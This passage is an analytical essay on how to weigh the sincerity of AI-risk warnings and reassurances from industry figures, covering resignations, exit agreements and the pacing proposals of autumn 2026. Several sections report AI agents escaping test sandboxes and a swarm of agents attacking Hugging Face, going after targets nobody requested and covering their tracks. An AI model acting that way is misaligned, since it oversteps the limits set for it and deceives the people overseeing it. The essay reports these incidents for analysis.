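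Hinton probably gave up little by resigning from Google. He was 75 and told the BBC that it was time to retire. A decade earlier, he and two of his students had sold a small company to Google for $44 million. He could easily have afforded to resign even if he didn't believe his own warnings.

Hinton's warning carries weight because he had spent his career building the technology and hadn't been predicting disaster, so his past doesn't explain his alarm as a lifelong campaigner's would. The experiments on bias suggest that a change of mind like this persuades people if they attribute it to new evidence. He was also questioning the value of his life's work, although saying that he helped to invent something that could end civilisation also implies that his work was important.

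Even listeners who trust him completely don't get a precise estimate of the odds of an AI catastrophe. Lichtenberg reports his estimate as 10% to 20%, while Alexander quotes him at 10% to 50%.

### Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit papers

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release that included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, putting at risk shares that Alexander values at $2 million and press reports at the time valued at about $1.7 million. Kokotajlo said they made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

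The terms are well documented, but the value of his shares is known mainly from his own account. Kelsey Piper of Vox published the terms in May 2024, and then published company documents, signed by Sam Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' shares. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never used it. Within days, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the promise.

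OpenAI's later decision to let Kokotajlo keep his shares doesn't weaken the signal, because he had to decide before he knew about it. If he thought there was only a one-in-four chance that OpenAI would take the shares, refusing to sign the non-disparagement agreement had an expected cost of about $500,000. It was hard to see in April 2024 how a little-known researcher could earn that back by criticising his former employer, so someone insincere would almost certainly have signed. Of the resignations here, this one comes closest to meeting the separating condition.

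Unlike most people who have left AI companies, Kokotajlo also has a forecasting record that outsiders can check. In 2021 he published a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026 that anticipated American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. According to Alexander, Kokotajlo now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, but a good record on chips and budgets is only weak support for that estimate.

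Some sincere people signed agreements not to criticize the company they were leaving. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left OpenAI about a year earlier, wrote that he had signed only to keep his shares. Anthropic later acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms, and released the people who had signed them. Nobody outside the companies can say how many warnings such agreements prevented.

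### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, including Kokotajlo and Hilton, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The signatories argued that AI companies know a lot about the risks of their systems but have little obligation to share what they know. They thought ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws mainly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried them was legal.

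They asked the companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to let staff criticise openly as long as they protect trade secrets. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. If that failed, they wanted companies not to punish anyone who went public with confidential information.

Six of the thirteen signatories withheld their names, including all four who then worked at OpenAI. Outsiders can infer little about sincerity from an anonymous signature, because the signatory risks only being identified, but the anonymity suggests that staff expected to be punished for speaking. Evidence from other companies supports that expectation. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees who exposed a fraud under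 their own names, 82% said that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

Protecting whistleblowers has an awkward effect on signalling. If speaking costs nothing, attention-seekers can do it too, so each warning means less. But a high price silences most of the sincere people as well, and then a listener can learn almost nothing from silence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular employee is seriously alarmed, with these invented rates of speaking out:

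| | Speaking is costly | Speaking is protected |
|---|---|---|
| Alarmed employees who speak out | 10% | 80% |
| Other employees who speak out | 1% | 10% |
| Listener's belief that the employee is alarmed, after a warning | 71% | 67% |
| Listener's belief that the employee is alarmed, after silence | 19% | 5% |

Protecting staff who speak out makes their warnings slightly less convincing here, but it makes their silence much more informative. If listeners hear no warnings and know that staff can speak safely, they have good reason to think the staff aren't alarmed.

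Paying whistleblowers can also help uncover the truth. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where American law often gives whistleblowers a share of the money recovered, and 14% in other industries. These employees had an obvious interest in being believed, but investigators could check the companies' accounts. There are no comparable records for checking an engineer's claim that superintelligence will be uncontrollable.

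California adopted some of the letter's proposals in September 2025. Senate Bill 53 bars large AI developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, and requires the companies to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The protection against punishment covers staff who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a researcher who trains models might not qualify.

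By July 2026, some employees of AI companies could warn the public without resigning and had less need to stay anonymous. Lichtenberg reports that over 1,100 people who worked at these companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders, urged Washington in an open letter to back tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

### Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on pretraining, the main stage of building a large model, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He announced it in seven posts on X. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the posts had 169 million views five days later. Coxon wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives", and that the developers themselves "earnestly believe" AI could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. He added that this was not a marketing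 stunt.

Coxon told Axios that he left before any of his Anthropic equity vested. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had been there four months and needed six to vest. Both figures come from Coxon, and the article gives no value for the shares. Alexander thinks he "likely" gave up millions, which is plausible if that includes everything he would have earned by staying for years.

The cost of leaving two months early was smaller. For a sense of scale, Andrew Ho left OpenAI after eight months with about $700,000 in equity, according to Roytburg (2026), in *'I'm just stuck'*. At that rate, six months would be worth roughly $500,000, although Anthropic's terms may be quite different. (Ho says that the shares are overvalued, which is a true statement against interest from someone who still holds them.)

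Someone seeking fame could have waited until November, collected the shares and then resigned. Waiting might have lost Coxon his audience, since he thinks his posts spread because they came soon after reports of AI models breaking out of their test environments. But he couldn't have known how large the audience would be. Jan Leike, a far more senior researcher, had drawn 6.1 million views when he left OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar complaint. Giving up perhaps half a million dollars for a small chance of fame would have been a poor bet, so the condition probably holds for Coxon too, though less clearly than for Kokotajlo.

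Jacob Coxon gained a lot from his public warning. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* points out that he had a Wikipedia article within a day, and more career choices than the week before. He gave The Wall Street Journal an exclusive before posting, so he was hoping for attention, but a sincere person with an urgent warning would hope for it too.

Coxon's disclosure about money is also an incomplete defence. He said that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", but he still holds equity in OpenAI. He was speaking against his own interest if warnings frighten investors away, but he could still profit if talk of dangerous machines attracts them, as the advertising theory predicts.

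Coxon's central claim was about what his colleagues believe, and they could confirm or deny it. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% within the next decade, a longer period than Coxon's "by the end of the decade". Another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Dario Amodei, quoted by paddo, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

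Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found these replies more shocking than the original posts, because former employees had said such things before. The replies are good evidence that Anthropic's staff mean what they say about extinction, but weaker evidence that they are right, because people who work together tend to hear the same arguments.

Coxon had weaker evidence that the companies were behaving irresponsibly. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was concerned that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners, a claim outsiders can judge without having worked at one.

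### Alarmed before they arrived

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the best sceptical account of Coxon's resignation, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fears were "heartfelt" but argues that he had them before he took the job. Coxon held a fellowship in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics with technology. Goertzel reports that in 2022 Coxon received a scholarship of about $20,000 from a foundation that funds effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and in which many people worry about AI. Goertzel takes the sum from another organisation's reading of the foundation's filings, and admits that the records no longer seem to be public.

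If this is right, the resignation is weaker evidence that he saw something alarming at the company. A researcher who becomes frightened while working there has probably seen something, but one who was already frightened when he joined may have seen nothing new, and would have given the same warning even if the danger were small. Still, he worked on the models for three years, and might have become less worried if they had looked harmless. Goertzel is also an interested party, since he has spent decades trying to build human-level AI.

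Some people joined an AI company because they were already worried about AI, including many of the safety researchers who have since left. Listeners can ask when a person who left first became worried, and which of the things they expected to see they then saw.

### Nonprofits and rivals

What people do after leaving an AI company over safety affects how strongly their departure signals concern. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit that does research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left around the same time and founded Anthropic. Both men worried about the danger, but Christiano's departure is the stronger signal, because someone who cared only about money had little reason to start a research nonprofit, while an ambitious person with no worries about safety might well have started a competitor.

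Listeners learn little about whether Amodei was worried from the fact that he left, even though Anthropic's founders took a real risk, since most new companies fail. His early warnings are better evidence of his sincerity. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned in May 2024 after disputes over safety and founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion within months. Leike joined Anthropic two weeks after leaving. Moving to a rival may be the best way to make AI safer, as Leike presumably thought, but it also keeps the person who leaves well paid and can make the race worse. The race that Coxon complained about in 2026 was between OpenAI and a company founded by OpenAI's own safety-minded former staff.

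Nonprofits have interests too. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of what advanced AI may do, and donors are more likely to fund such work if they think the danger is serious. This interest arose after he resigned, so listeners have more reason to discount his later statements than his first. Coxon may follow Kokotajlo, as he told Time that he hoped to do work "in that vein". Gizmodo reports that he might otherwise work for an auditing or transparency agency.

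Among the people who left AI companies with warnings, Mrinank Sharma probably had the least to gain. He led a safeguards research team at Anthropic and resigned in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". He planned to become invisible and study poetry. PC Gamer called his resignation letter one of the "wackiest" its readers would ever see. Someone faking concern to advance a career would probably not have left that way, but his resignation post reached only about a million views.

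### The people who stay

Audiences hear from the few employees who leave AI companies and speak publicly, and seldom from the many who stay or leave quietly. If one employee in a thousand would come to believe a catastrophe was approaching even if none was coming, a company with 5,000 staff would have about five alarmed employees on average, and a better than 99% chance of at least one. If all five resigned, they would pass every test of sincerity, and journalists would interview them rather than the other 4,995.

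The silence of employees who stay is also hard to interpret. Some aren't worried, some are worried but think they can do more good inside, and others are waiting for their shares to vest. The July letter and the replies to Coxon suggest that many current employees are concerned, although neither gives a percentage.

Surveys of researchers avoid part of this problem because researchers can take part without resigning. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. People who left AI companies often give much higher estimates. Christiano spoke of an even chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level, and Kokotajlo's figure is 80%. So the worry is common among researchers who never worked for an AI company, but the estimates of the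 most famous leavers are not typical.

### How the public received them

Most reported figures on Coxon's reception are view counts. The Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that his posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can account for several. A view also doesn't show whether the reader believed the post, laughed at it or scrolled past.

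The reach of Coxon's posts is weak evidence of their credibility. Lichtenberg describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep encountering it, whether or not it is true. He also thinks Coxon found an audience already angry with the industry. In February and March 2026, American opinion on data centres had shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition. If he is right, the posts did well partly because many readers already distrusted the companies, which is a poor reason to believe a claim about extinction.

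Politicians responded within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, who was already preparing a bill to pause AI development, wrote that "the very people building this technology admit" the danger. "Admit" implies that the warning went against the speakers' interests, which would not be true if the advertising theory is right.

Others focused more on Coxon's advice than on his motives. Fortune (2026) complained that the public was left "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". Coxon did tell Time that he wanted, at a minimum, the leading companies to agree not to speed up the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

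A large sacrifice doesn't guarantee public sympathy. Edward Snowden gave up his career and his life in America to reveal the National Security Agency's surveillance programmes. When Pew Research Center polled Americans in June 2013, 49% thought the leak served the public interest, 44% thought it harmed it, and 54% wanted the government to prosecute him. People who disagreed about Snowden's character could still accept that the programmes existed, because he had provided documents. Documents also settled the dispute over OpenAI's exit terms, which the company abandoned within about a week of Vox's first report.

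## Reassurance from people with a stake in AI

Kokotajlo and Coxon gave up money to warn the public. People who say the danger is small rarely give up anything to say so, and many of them sell AI, invest in it or supply the chips it runs on. Reassurance is also the normal way to sell a product. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*, the branding columnist Rob Walker asks readers to imagine Steve Jobs launching the iPhone by dwelling on how it might damage attention spans. He writes that successful brands led with "wonder, not worry", and he wants AI companies to do the same without hiding the risks.

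A listener who discounts Dario Amodei's warnings because he runs an AI company should therefore ask what the reassurers stand to gain as well.

### Andreessen's case against panic

Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) a week after the extinction statement. He said on a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (quoted in Shin, 2023).

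He mainly argues that it is a "category error" to expect AI to decide to kill people. In his view, animals and humans have drives because evolution made them compete to survive, while AI is code that people own and control, so it has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He also complains that people who warn of extinction never give a testable hypothesis or say what would prove them wrong.

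His complaint about testability is fair, but it applies equally to his own claim that AI won't destroy the world. The toaster argument is weaker, because a program doesn't have to be alive to do harm while carrying out a task. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Andreessen has a large financial stake in AI. His investment firm, a16z, advertises a portfolio of AI companies on its website, and it led a $150 million investment in the chatbot company Character.AI three months before the essay. He has since helped fund the political network that opposes state AI rules. In the essay he says that professional AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers" and that readers should treat their statements accordingly. The same rule applies to his essay, because he has a financial interest in optimism about AI.

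Andreessen also applies the rule loosely. The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, followed Andreessen's link for the claim that universities pay people to attack AI. It led to a Stanford project in which existing staff studied AI's benefits and dangers, and found many benefits and some reasons to worry.

### A letter from Britain's computing profession

BCS, the professional body for computing in Britain, released an open letter in July 2023 to counter "AI doom", according to the BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good*. The letter begins "AI is not an existential threat to humanity" (BCS, 2023). It predicts that AI will do a great deal of good if people make the right choices about how to build and use it. This condition makes the reassurance hard to test, because BCS could blame any disaster on bad decisions.

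BCS's chief executive, Rashik Parmar, said the letter showed that the technology community doesn't expect a "nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords" (UKTN, *AI won't be 'evil robot overlords', says BCS chief*, 2023). But the letter only shows that about 1,300 people were willing to sign it. BCS has roughly 70,000 members, and nobody knows how many of the others disagreed, hadn't heard of the letter or didn't get around to signing.

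The letter also asked for professional standards in AI jobs and well-funded regulation, so BCS wasn't simply arguing for light rules. But BCS awards chartered status to IT professionals, and it would have more people to certify if a government adopted its standards. It benefits most if the public thinks AI should continue but is risky enough to need qualified professionals.

The signatories were a mixed group. BCS's *The future of AI* lists the chairman of a business consultancy and the professor who chairs BCS's own AI group. UKTN also names the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had no AI company to protect.

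### LeCun at Meta and at his own company

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He is the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried about AI, according to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

In January 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun told TIME that the idea of AI threatening humanity's existence was "preposterous". He argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. Stuart Russell and others reply that a machine doesn't need that desire, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody can switch the machine off.

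Meta had a particular reason to welcome LeCun's view. The company let anyone download its models, a policy that Perrigo, in *Scrutinizing Meta's top AI scientist*, associates with LeCun's leadership. Meta could not take back a model once people had downloaded it, so a government that became frightened of powerful AI would probably have restricted Meta's releases before restricting its competitors' chatbots.

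LeCun has since left Meta and now chairs a start-up, AMI Labs. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that the company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion. AMI is trying to build systems that reason better than today's language models, so when LeCun says that language models are limited, he is also making the case for his own company. Nvidia is one of AMI's investors, so a listener who hears from both LeCun and Nvidia's chief executive that extinction is nonsense is hearing from two people with a financial connection.

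He was expressing this opinion long before AMI existed, and it didn't change when he changed jobs. It is probably sincere, for the same reason that Amodei's 2013 warnings were.

His more recent arguments are specific enough to assess. He told Forlini that the rogue agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the companies had put them in badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain software during tests. He called such incidents "totally preventable". That may be true, but the best-funded companies in the field didn't prevent them, which is a reason to worry about future ones. He argued at a forum in Seoul that AI improves gradually in many areas, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). This is a good argument against a sudden takeover, but it doesn't rule out people losing control slowly.

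He has been less consistent about the motives of people who warn about AI. In May 2026 he advised the public not to listen to AI chief executives because they have a "vested interest" in making their products sound powerful, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). In October he told Forlini that their warnings were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If the warnings are bad marketing, they go against the executives' own interests and deserve more weight than he gives them.

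LeCun's record as a forecaster is also mixed. He said on a podcast in 2022 that a model trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table moves the object on it. GPT-4 could answer such questions the following year. In May 2026 he said that AI was "still not very good at reasoning". In Seoul five months later, he said that it mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software. This record is a reason to doubt his estimates of how soon AI will become very capable, though it has less bearing on whether such an AI would be dangerous.

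### Huang's criticism of warnings

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has repeatedly criticised warnings about AI. In June 2025 he told a conference in Paris that he disagreed with "almost everything" said by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He said Amodei believes AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it (Nusca (2025), in *Jensen Huang has a bone to pick with Dario Amodei*). Anthropic answered that Huang was putting words in Amodei's mouth, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang hits back at Anthropic CEO's warning*. In January 2026, Windows Central reports, Huang said that chief executives who warn about AI have "deeply conflicted" intentions because they run companies, though he also runs one.

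Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang made his fullest case in September 2026, when he told CBS that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and that people who warned of it must have "ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*). He thinks safety is mainly an engineering problem that companies should solve by assigning more engineers to it. He also thinks existing laws should hold companies responsible for any harm, and he suspects that some spread fear to escape those laws. Elsewhere that month, he compared AI with cars, which became safer as the technology improved (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*).

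Huang also rejected Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of catastrophe as "not grounded on science" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). Hinton had called such figures a "wild guess". But Huang's own estimate of zero has no better scientific basis, and it is more extreme. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can shift a belief that starts at exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Huang presumably meant "negligible", though, and he was talking only about 2030.

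In the interview Scribner describes, Huang told the podcaster Ezra Klein that warnings could discourage young people from going to college, and that the track record of people who predict doom is "literally horrible". The first point is a reason to give warnings carefully, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small. The second is weaker because extinction forecasts can't build up a good record, since nobody would survive to record a correct one. Listeners have to judge forecasters on the smaller predictions they made along the way.

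Like BCS, Nvidia does best if customers are somewhat worried. Hong points out that fast development sells chips, but so would heavier spending on protection against rogue agents. Scribner reports that Huang has suggested some of the frightening talk is meant to bring in business for cybersecurity firms. Five days after Scribner's article appeared, Nvidia released its own product for controlling AI agents, and one of its executives said the product "could have stopped" the attack on Hugging Face.

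In October Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in Berlin that warnings of the end of civilisation were "cheap" and "made up". He was at the end of a European tour on which Nvidia pledged nearly $10 billion in investment and urged Europe to move faster on AI, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia boss criticises 'cheap' AI doomsday warnings* (2026). Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker gives up nothing by making it, a description that fits both his denial and many of the warnings.

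Young Americans distrust Huang about as much as they distrust Amodei. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* reports that in a survey of 1,088 people aged 18 to 34, about 70% did not trust Huang to act responsibly on AI, and 75% did not trust Amodei. The question was about their conduct rather than their statements, but neither man seems to have earned much goodwill with his message.

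### What an expected reassurance is worth

An audience learns little when a speaker who profits from calm says the danger is small, even if that is true. An investor in AI would probably say so in either case. The table uses invented rates to show how much the speaker matters. Its last column gives the probability a listener assigns to the risk being high after hearing the speaker call it small, starting from 20%.

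| Speaker | Calls the risk small if it is low | Calls the risk small if it is high | Listener's belief that the risk is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor in AI | 90% | 70% | 16% |
| Academic with no stake | 70% | 20% | 7% |
| Head of an AI safety charity | 30% | 3% | 2% |

The charity's head is the most persuasive of the three because donors would lose interest if people believed the reassurance. The investor is most informative when he doesn't offer reassurance. At these rates, he stays quiet or gives a warning 30% of the time if the risk is high and 10% of the time if it is low. A listener who notices the lack of reassurance should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the risk is high from 20% to 43%.

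Similarly, in Crawford and Sobel's model, a statement that the risk is low is vague when the speaker wants loose rules and fairly precise when the speaker wants strict ones.

For this reason, Huang's concessions are stronger evidence than his denials. In January 2026 he said it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either side of the argument entirely, according to TechSpot. Shortly before the CBS interview, Donald Trump phoned Huang while he was on stage and called fear of AI a hoax, but Huang didn't adopt the word. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, recounts that he even said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control, which a chip seller has no commercial reason to say.

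### Independent reassurers and paid warners

Some people who doubt the danger have little to gain from doubting it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, joined LeCun in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023 to argue against the motion that AI research poses an existential threat. Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for it. Support for Mitchell and LeCun's side rose from 33% of the audience before the debate to 36% afterwards. At Princeton, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did, and that people will have time to adapt. They have a stake in pleasing readers of their book *AI Snake Oil*, but it is tiny next to Huang's stake in AI.

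Andreessen is also right that some people earn a living by warning about AI. A researcher at an AI safety charity would have to find another job if the danger turned out to be imaginary, so a listener should discount that researcher's warnings somewhat. LeCun made a related complaint to Forlini, saying that many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push". He meant effective altruism, so he was accusing them of one-sidedness rather than greed.

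Salaries can't settle how dangerous AI is, because each side includes people who aren't paid to take it. Mitchell or Narayanan and Kapoor are better sources than Huang for the claim that the danger is small, even where they all make the same point.

### Why bad news is easier to believe

Reassurers also have a disadvantage unrelated to their interests. In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic asked 103 college students to imagine 45 news events at a nuclear power plant near their homes and rate how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news, such as a cover-up of a safety problem, had much more effect than good news, such as a year without incidents. Slovic called this the asymmetry principle, meaning that trust is easier to destroy than to create.

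Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found in 2001 that people had more confidence in studies showing a health risk than in studies showing none.

Some of this asymmetry is reasonable. Suppose a badly run plant has a 10% chance of an accident each year and a well-run one has a 1% chance. An accident is ten times as likely at the badly run plant, but a quiet year is only 1.1 times as likely at the well-run one (99% against 90%), so it takes about 24 quiet years to offset the evidence from one accident. A year without an AI disaster is similarly weak evidence that AI is safe.

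Later studies found limits to the tendency for bad news to affect trust more than good news. In a 2004 study, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon asked 396 people in Britain how various events would affect their trust in the people managing genetically modified food. Those with firm views for or against the technology mostly took the events as support for what they already thought. Bad news had the larger effect mainly on people in the middle. Mathew White and Richard Eiser reported in 2005 that the asymmetry was weaker for general policies than for specific events, and weaker for less frightening industries.

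The size of the handicap therefore depends on the audience. According to Walker, 57% of Americans in a March 2026 NBC poll thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Bad news about AI fits what most of them already believe, unlike reassurance. This may make warnings more persuasive than they deserve to be, because matching an audience's expectations doesn't make a statement more likely to be true.

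### The "Frank Statement"

People also remember reassurances that turned out to be false. On 4 January 1954, after experiments in which cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." They also promised to fund research into the question, led by a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity".

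The Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that cigarettes were harmful. At least one tobacco company already had reason to know this, because a chemist at R. J. Reynolds had reviewed the evidence in 1953 and found that it tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the tobacco companies had deceived the public for decades.

A smoker in 1954 could have discounted the advertisement without knowing any of this. The companies would have published it whether cigarettes were harmless or deadly, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1. The promise of research might have been some evidence, but the industry paid for the committee and controlled it. American cigarette consumption per adult fell in 1953 and 1954, then rose for most of the next decade, although new filter brands probably contributed to the rise.

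### How a reassurer could earn belief

An AI company could show that it thinks its product is safe by accepting liability for the harm the product causes. Suppose that accepting liability lets a company skip an approval process that would cost it $100 million. A company that knows it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 billion accident would expect to pay $10 million in damages, so it would accept. One that knows its chance is 1 in 20 would expect to pay $500 million, so it would refuse. Accepting liability is a weaker signal about accidents whose damages exceed what the company owns, and it can't show confidence that the product won't cause human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

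Huang wants to hold AI companies to existing law, which is consistent with his view that the danger is manageable. But the companies that would pay are mostly Nvidia's customers, so he has much less to lose by saying this than Altman or Amodei would.

Reassurers can also make predictions that would test their claims. Huang's zero chance of catastrophe by 2030 is a weak test. If someone else put the chance at 10%, the world's survival would favour Huang's forecast by a ratio of only 1.1, the same as one quiet year at the power plant. LeCun could offer a stronger test. If rogue incidents are totally preventable, he could name a standard for sandboxes and say how many escapes he expects in the next year from companies that follow it.

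Outside testing can also reassure people if the company being tested can't control the result. The only positive event that raised trust substantially in Slovic's study was the creation of an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down. The tobacco companies offered research but gave no one that kind of power. Nvidia has already made a claim that outsiders could test. Independent engineers could rerun the attack on Hugging Face with Nvidia's new product switched on and publish what happened.

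## The company heads' call to slow down in autumn 2026

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for AI development to slow down in the same month that Jensen Huang gave his "0% chance" interview. Their request differed from the extinction statement they had signed in 2023 because a company can start slowing down by itself. By December both companies had held back some work, so audiences could compare the two men's statements with what their companies had given up.

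### Amodei, Altman and the president

Sam Altman supported slowing AI development before Dario Amodei's essay made the idea famous. He and other AI leaders said in July that they favoured "pacing" AI, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. On 11 September, three days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, news broke that Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company was open to slowing down alongside other laboratories. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already paused some development.

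Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" the next day and gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to help build its successors, and he feared it could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack, also alarmed him. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

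Listeners can believe Amodei's account of the Hugging Face attack without trusting him, because two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated it. They found that about 700 agents took part and tried to cover their tracks, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). It suited Amodei to dwell on a competitor's accident, but he also admitted to similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic. Believing his forecast about the internet requires more trust in him, because it rests mostly on his own judgement. The article also reports that the companies had deliberately removed safeguards in these tests, so the incidents are weaker evidence about models in ordinary use.

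His plan had three steps. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, whether or not anyone else did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. The governments of those countries would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Only the first step required Anthropic to give up anything unilaterally. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a sensible aim, but it also means that Anthropic could support the second and third steps without giving anything up, so its support is weak evidence of sincerity.

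He also wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. The pause proposed then would have helped Anthropic catch up with OpenAI, so someone thinking only about the race had a reason to support it. That weakens the cynical explanation that he changed his mind because Anthropic took the lead.

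Altman backed Amodei's call the same day. In a post on X on Monday, 14 September, he welcomed federal safety rules but said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for them or for an antitrust exemption (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). Amodei had asked Washington for such an exemption because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. To a suspicious listener, the request sounds like an attempt to form a cartel, and Altman's willingness to start without the exemption partly answers that suspicion.

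His offer was vaguer. ABC7 Los Angeles quotes him as saying that pacing should make development "slower than it otherwise could be". Nobody outside OpenAI can observe how fast development otherwise could be, so outsiders can't tell whether the company is keeping this promise. He was more specific about documentation, saying that OpenAI now writes safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe, before training runs that it expects to increase capability significantly.

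Altman also accepted that the shift towards safety would have drawbacks, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He warned about losing control of AI and about AI power becoming concentrated among a few entities, Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. The warning about concentrated power could be a statement against interest from the head of a leading company, or a complaint about a competitor that had pulled ahead.

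Elon Musk also endorsed the call, and pointed to a 2014 post in which he had compared AI's dangers with those of nuclear weapons. The apparent agreement may hide a conflict of interest between the leading company and its competitors. The leader stays ahead if every company slows down by the same proportion, but the others catch up if a rule stops everyone at a fixed level of capability. Amodei's phrase about commercial advantage suggests that he had a proportional slowdown in mind, while the pause that Musk signed up to in 2023 was a stop at a fixed level.

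The Associated Press reported that Donald Trump rejected the warnings on the same Monday, calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". A hoax is a deliberate deception, so he was accusing the company heads of insincerity, not just of being wrong. He had interests of his own, since he opposed a slowdown that he said would benefit China.

He softened over the next two months. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but he still opposed "any form of robust regulation". Reuters and Bloomberg reported the November remarks.

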